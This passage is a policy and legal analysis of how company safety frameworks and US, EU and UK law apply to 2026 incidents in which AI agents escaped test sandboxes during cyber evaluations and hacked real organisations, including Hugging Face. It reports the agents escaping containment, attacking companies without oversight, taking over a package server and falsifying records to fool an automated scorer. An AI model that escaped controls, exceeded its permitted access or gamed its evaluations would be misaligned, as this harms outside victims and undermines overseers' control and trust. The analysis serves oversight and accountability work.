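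Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the development or release plans that depend on it. They must then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks others have already created.

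Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also briefs it regularly. These powers could help the trust find out why a test failed, if the matter reaches a Risk Report. They give it no say in whether an evaluation starts and no way to stop one.

Google DeepMind's main internal check also comes before release. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

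### What the qualifiers leave to the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' promises on outside testing. Anthropic says that external parties will conduct evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same words. OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

OpenAI promises outside testing only if the company itself judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and that an outside test is available and feasible. If an evaluator were too busy, or a test would take longer than the release schedule allows, OpenAI could go ahead alone without breaking its promise. The Frontier Governance Framework is weaker still, since it says only that the company "may solicit and obtain" outside input.

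The phrase "as appropriate" lets Anthropic decide whether to use outsiders, and for which tests. Google DeepMind says on its website that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate". Under this wording, the company accepts whatever the law requires as a minimum and decides for itself whether to do more.

Some of Anthropic's duties are firmer. It must obtain a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. "Highly capable" means able to automate AI research, so exceptional hacking ability would not count. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

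OpenAI requires third-party security audits for High models, based on established information security standards. Such an audit could well find weak access controls. It might also reveal that an agent can escape through a package server, depending on how far the auditor considers threats other than human intruders.

### Reporting when a test fails

Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff assess an event, investigate its cause and decide whether the company must report it. The applicable law determines who must be told and by when. Where no law requires a report, staff consider whether any other outreach is "advisable". Even warning an organisation whose systems a model has broken into is therefore left to the company's judgement unless the law requires it.

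Under Anthropic's internal reporting procedure, staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its policy, and the company must investigate. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" tell the public. But a test can go badly wrong without breaching the policy. The policy does not require test environments to be offline, so the open connection behind Anthropic's incidents was not in itself a violation.

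Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, must also mention noteworthy departures from the safety measures described in earlier reports. A containment failure might count as such a departure, but the report could come months later. Anthropic went well beyond what its policy required when it published its findings in July, six days after identifying the three incidents.

### Changes since the July incidents

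Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect three weeks before the company disclosed its intrusions. Its five changes concern the automated research threshold, the circulation and coverage of Risk Reports, redactions, and how outside reviewers divide their work. None changes how cyber evaluations are run. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company has introduced new controls and restarted external evaluations. Those controls apply to the tests, but Anthropic could adopt them without changing the policy.

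In its incident report, OpenAI announced tighter network protections across its research systems, stronger confinement of running agents, automated security testing, more monitoring and a centralised incident response process. These measures are the most direct response so far to what went wrong, but they are a plan in a technical report. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework, and it has not promised to do the same if it changes this plan. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules.

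In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. That is much earlier than at Google DeepMind, where the safety case precedes broad deployment. It might also have helped with the warning signs of May, which came from training. But the safety case would be due before training starts, and a cyber evaluation may take place months later on a finished model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposal would cover such a test only if the developer had to include later evaluations in the case or revise the case before each one.

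### The argument over flexible wording

Anthropic makes the fullest case for loose wording, drawing on its own experience. When it revised its policy in 2024, it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A requirement to evaluate models every three months had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. The company later found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. In its proposals for legislation, Anthropic also warns against locking in technical approaches that may soon make no sense.

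Competition is the other reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026, the company replaced that promise with narrower conditions for delay, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. It still commits to delay in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

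Critics reply that such loose wording makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI did not state how confident it had to be in its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone independently checked whether developers complied with their frameworks. Anthropic's annual procedural review partly answers that criticism.

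*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' frameworks and found a median of 20% for risk governance and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. The scores predate the latest versions, but the comparison between the two areas is still useful. The best practices developers already use would have earned 75% for governance and 39% for risk analysis. One explanation offered is that governance can borrow from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk are still being invented.

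This weakens the case for flexibility as it applies to the July failures. A company can reasonably keep changing its hacking benchmarks as models improve, but a rule that someone must confirm that a sandbox is offline, or that a named person must be able to stop a run, would go out of date much more slowly. OpenAI's detailed security requirements for High models show that a framework can be specific where good practice is already established.

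Anthropic acknowledges that, under its approach, developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment or an adequate safeguard. In the long term, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

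## What does United States law require?

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the specific duties of frontier developers come from the laws of three states. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents to the state, but none sets detailed rules for running cyber evaluations.

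### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definition of a frontier model applies whether or not the model is released, so it would include the research model behind most of the July attack if OpenAI used enough computing power to train it.

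California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the topics the framework must address, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the response to critical safety incidents and the risks of internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each topic. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

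However, a developer can violate state law by breaking a promise it has published. OpenAI's sandboxing commitment could therefore support a legal claim, but the claim would have to show that the restrictions on the July sandbox were too weak to meet the commitment. SB 53 also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

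Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a new frontier model available to third parties, and large developers must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. This duty does not apply to models that stay inside the company. The main source of information on those models is a summary that large developers send to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The provision, quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES.

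SB 53 does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a cyber evaluation counts. Even if one does, the developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. It could comply without mentioning which safeguards it had switched off for a test or how it had isolated the agents.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential. Cal OES must publish anonymised summaries, but California law forbids it to include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

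The law also protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who discloses information about catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and the employee can sue if they do. But Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors. Neither someone at Irregular who noticed an open internet connection nor an outside reviewer from METR would have this protection.

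A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek it. A company hacked by an AI agent could not sue under SB 53, although it might have a claim under other laws.

### Applying SB 53 to the July intrusion

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them refer to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

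- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Facts of the July intrusion | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents copied private code; no known injury | No |
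| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no known harm on the required scale | No, on the ordinary reading |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents; no known injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified records during a hacking test | Uncertain |

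The injury requirement rules out two of these categories. A developer can lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it as a loss of control, if nobody is hurt. The catastrophic-risk category does not apply because the statute defines that risk as one of mass casualties or enormous losses, and nothing on that scale happened. The agents' conduct otherwise matches the definition in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. One could argue that a risk "materialises" as soon as some of the feared harm occurs, but that reading does not fit well with the scale of harm in the definition.

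The deception category is harder to judge. Some agents falsified records of their actions, but METR thinks these were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, which may not be part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The sandbox escape defeated a control, but it did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deceptive technique.

News reports have described the exception for evaluations more broadly than its wording supports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The San Francisco news site Mission Local likewise describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. But the exception applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym's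 creators designed it to measure hacking, so the exception probably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test naturally invites agents to get around security controls, but it had told the agents that only the specified flaw counted.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute does not define how large an increase is material, or what to compare it with. The argument for reporting is that hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a real company without their developer's knowledge, and similar conduct against a hospital or power grid could be far more dangerous. However, the known falsifications were minor and the intrusion did not depend on them. Because the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, the severity of the hacking may not be enough.

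Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow spoke before METR published its evidence of falsified records in late August. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could reach a different conclusion, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

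If the intrusion was reportable, the deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the intrusion by then, so a report might have given the state little new information. Earlier warning signs, such as the agents' takeover of the package server in June, had no outside victim who could have made them public. There are the same obstacles to counting them as reportable under the definition.

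State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. The bill counted a model acting on its own, in a way no user had requested, as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Prosecutors would have had to prove the increase in risk, so Wiener's claim is plausible but not certain.

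OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, which does not depend on injury or catastrophic risk.

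### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than it is now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

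The main difference between New York's law and California's is the deadline for reporting an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York allows 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the act's definition of an incident, which closely follows California's. But the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and could use it to clarify what developers must report.

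Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also follows the California model. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, just before the intrusion. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

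| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
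| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Annual |

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. Each year, a third party must check whether the developer complies with the act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the requirement's start date as 1 January 2028. The act also sets rules on auditor access, record retention and publication of the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

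A compliance auditor would check whether the developer had published an adequate framework, sent the required summaries and reported qualifying incidents, rather than inspect a particular test. The audit would probably cover a test's sandbox only if the developer had made a relevant commitment in its framework. Even then, a yearly audit could come many months after a test, and the audit requirement does not oblige a developer to wait for the auditor's approval before running the test.

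### Assessors and auditors in California

California legislators considered a similar duty in SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis from July 2025, the bill then included annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, with a delayed start to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Instead of audits, the final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties. In July 2026, Latham & Watkins noted that the Illinois audit requirement had no equivalent in California or New York law.

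Two other California bills concern the people who would do such work. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence against some lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The private bodies would have set much of the detailed standard and checked developers against it, under state oversight.

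AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and rules on their independence. It would not have required developers to commission audits. Such a register would support a law like Illinois' by giving the state some control over who counts as an auditor, but it would not by itself give anyone access to a cyber evaluation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

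California sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November 2026, although Cal OES considered it outside SB 53's reporting duty. The California Attorney General's Office cites two much older and broader laws on the cover page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights shared by the public.

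California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that its public assurances about secure sandboxes and monitoring were misleading. The state wants a court to order changes to how OpenAI operates and impose civil penalties. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices.

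The state could win the unfair competition claim without proving that anyone was physically injured, so the claim fits the July facts better than SB 53's incident definition does. The state can also base this claim on violations of other laws, which might in principle include SB 53. The nuisance claim seems harder to prove because the known intrusions harmed particular organisations, while the state's theory depends largely on the wider danger to anyone with an internet-connected computer.

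According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that SB 53's reporting system had not made public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed fewer cases and that outside researchers had also found fewer. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all of them, so it is unclear how serious most were. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

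### Computer intrusion without human intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to identify a person or company that had this intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told KQED that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably be a crime if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. OpenAI meant its agents to attack the test targets, but no published evidence shows that anyone there meant them to attack Hugging Face.

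Recklessness is a weaker basis for a charge, because the part of the act that covers reckless damage still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally. A prosecutor could cite the decision to let the run continue after the alert of 27 June as evidence that OpenAI ignored a danger, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI intended the later break-in. The act also allows some victims to sue, though not over the negligent design of software. Hugging Face might do better with an ordinary negligence claim, but it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss that the law recognises.

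Breach-notification laws do not usually depend on the intruder's intent. California's law requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain personal information it holds, including some login details. A court might have to decide whether an AI agent's access counts as acquisition by a "person", but the agent's developer could plausibly count as that person. If Hugging Face's exposed credentials met the law's definition of personal information, Hugging Face would have to notify the residents affected because it held the data.

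Breach-notification law leaves a gap when the victim has not noticed the intrusion. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic. Until then, the law would not have made them warn anyone, and it did not specifically require Anthropic to tell them. KQED found no law requiring public disclosure of AI containment failures the way California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

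### The federal position

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can use this access to test models and advise developers. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to order a test, inspect a sandbox or fine a company.

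The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has more to do with developers' internal conduct, including internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator and a board committee. But NPR describes it as nonbinding, and the accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that President Trump named Jay Clayton in October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but the appointment does not make the companies' commitments enforceable.

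The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have more leverage because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission could treat false public claims about containment or audits as deceptive, much as California does in its lawsuit. But an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law, and it does not require developers to report evaluations routinely.

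Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but Mission Local reported that month that members' demands for key OpenAI records had produced little. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wanted a federal AI safety institute with power to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model learns from rewards.

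Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit could block one, and Congress could override one with a federal law. SB 53 itself allows Cal OES to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, which developers could then follow instead of reporting separately under state law.

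## What do European and British rules require?

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable AI models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It is still uncertain whether these duties cover a model that a developer tests but never sells. The United Kingdom has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute tests models only with developers' agreement.

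### The AI Act's four duties

The duties fall on a "provider", a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

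The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, its release or its use;
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
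- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission counts cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike California's law, the Act does not limit this duty to risks of mass casualties or enormous losses. The cybersecurity duty protects the model from attackers, so it is less relevant to the July failures than it sounds. The duty to mitigate risks from development is a better basis for requiring a secure sandbox.

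The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking a company therefore counts only if it has one of these results.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves most of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed and Meta has not.

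The Code comes close to requiring reduced-safeguard evaluations. Developers must draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and must guard against a model hiding its abilities during a test. The Code suggests giving the model more computing time, better tools or additional training. Evaluators should also have adequate access, which can include the versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). These provisions do not require developers to switch off monitoring or let an agent act outside the exercise.

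The Code is less specific about containing the model during the test. Its security provisions mainly address theft and unauthorised access, but Delaney and colleagues point to an appendix that also requires protection against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. OpenAI's agents are not known to have done that in July, but barriers against it would also have helped keep them off the internet.

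Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. There are two exceptions:

- The developer has already shown that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has been through the full assessment.
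- The developer has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is narrower than OpenAI's promise to use third parties "when available and feasible", because the developer must have searched for them. The appendix covers evaluations of the model, but it does not require anyone to examine the developer's sandbox.

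The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

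The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, compared with 4 August under California's rule. The five-day category also explicitly covers hacking, while the Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not. A signatory might therefore report a break-in under the Code even if it could argue that the break-in was not a "serious incident" under the Act.

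### Does the Act cover a model that is only tested?

Two provisions of the Act appear to exclude unreleased models. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes both provisions at face value and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

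The testing exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That could help the Commission, because OpenAI's agents attacked real companies. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had planned to test inside a sandbox, so the agents' escape fits this definition poorly. AISI's test would come closer to meeting it, because AISI chose to connect its agents to the live internet.

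The main argument for wider coverage concerns models that a developer uses internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, bases it on the Act's distinction between models and systems. A system, such as an agent, combines a model with the tools and interfaces it needs to act. A developer can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer that integrates its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. An unreleased model could therefore come under Article 55 once European staff use it in, for example, a coding agent.

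Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act could oddly apply to an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model but not to one built on the developer's most capable general-purpose model. However, recital 97 contains an exception for models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would probably invoke this exception for research agents, and the Commission would have to show how the agents' work contributes to commercial products.

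Another argument relies on the Commission's guidelines, whose examples of placing a model on the market include its use for "internal processes". Pistillo finds this less persuasive because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

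A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models built and used solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between scientific research, which takes place on a laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and product research, which aims to improve a product or its production process. On that test, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one used to improve commercial models would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an imperfect guide, because some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

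The Code's signatories agree to assess and mitigate risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. A developer therefore cannot wait until launch day to start assessing a model it plans to sell. But this wording does not settle whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model that the legislation leaves out. Pistillo treats that question as separate from a developer's early duties for a model that the Act does cover.

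Even Pistillo's broad reading covers a model only once the developer starts using it internally, which leaves out earlier research and testing. The first cyber evaluation of a new model, when its capabilities are least certain, would usually happen in that earlier period and so would not be covered.

### Applying the Act to the July intrusion

OpenAI's agents ran on two models, and the Act may treat them differently.

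| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Was it on the EU market? | Yes, after its launch in July | No, and OpenAI did not intend to release it |
| Does the testing exclusion apply? | To tests before the launch, but not to later ones | Probably, unless OpenAI had already put the model into service internally in the EU |
| Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion? | Probably, if the launch came first and the harm was serious enough | Probably not, on the wording of the Act; the Commission takes a broader view |

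GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier case. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, points out that the model is a released product available in Europe, and that its provider must secure it and report serious incidents. It would seem a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that customers never received the version it tested without classifiers, because the Code calls for developers to test the least protected version of a model and does not treat that version as a separate product.

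Timing matters more to whether the testing exclusion applies. DW reported in July that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month. The June takeover of the package server therefore came before the launch and probably falls within the exclusion. The attack of 11 to 13 July falls outside it if the model was already on sale in Europe by then.

The Commission would also have to link Sol to the harm. Most of the agents involved ran on the research model, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, and agents running on the two models worked together. It is less clear whether the harm was serious enough. The agents copied private code and used stolen credentials, which may or may not count as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection obligations.

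The narrow reading is stronger for the research model, because OpenAI never placed it on the market and running it in a hacking test does not naturally count as putting it into service. The answer could change if OpenAI had also given the model to European staff for ordinary work, but no published account shows that it did. The exemption for scientific research would be harder for OpenAI to use, because the test was large, with tens of thousands of agents, and turned out not to be controlled.

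Experts disagree about whether the incident as a whole had to be reported. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Both positions make sense if the duty depends on which model was involved. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, the case for requiring a report would have been much weaker.

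Members of the European Parliament and the Commission also disagree about whether the Act applies during testing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". In the same article, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission could enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

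Regnier's position would address the risk people care about, but it is hard to find in the text because Article 2(8) has no exception for loss of control. The Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on Sol. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its legal exposure by running its most dangerous tests on models it never plans to sell.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during investigations and block a company's access to the EU market. The Commission was adding 38 people to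 the office and had launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers. By October the office employed around 125 people, which Benifei considers far too few.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to an official speaking on 31 July, both companies told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them publicly. This does not show that either company accepted a legal duty to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

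The AI Office first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

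One set of requests, on security, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Another, on copyright and training data, went to a larger group. *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had also sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations. That guidance could matter as much as the requests, because the Code leaves developers considerable room to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation.

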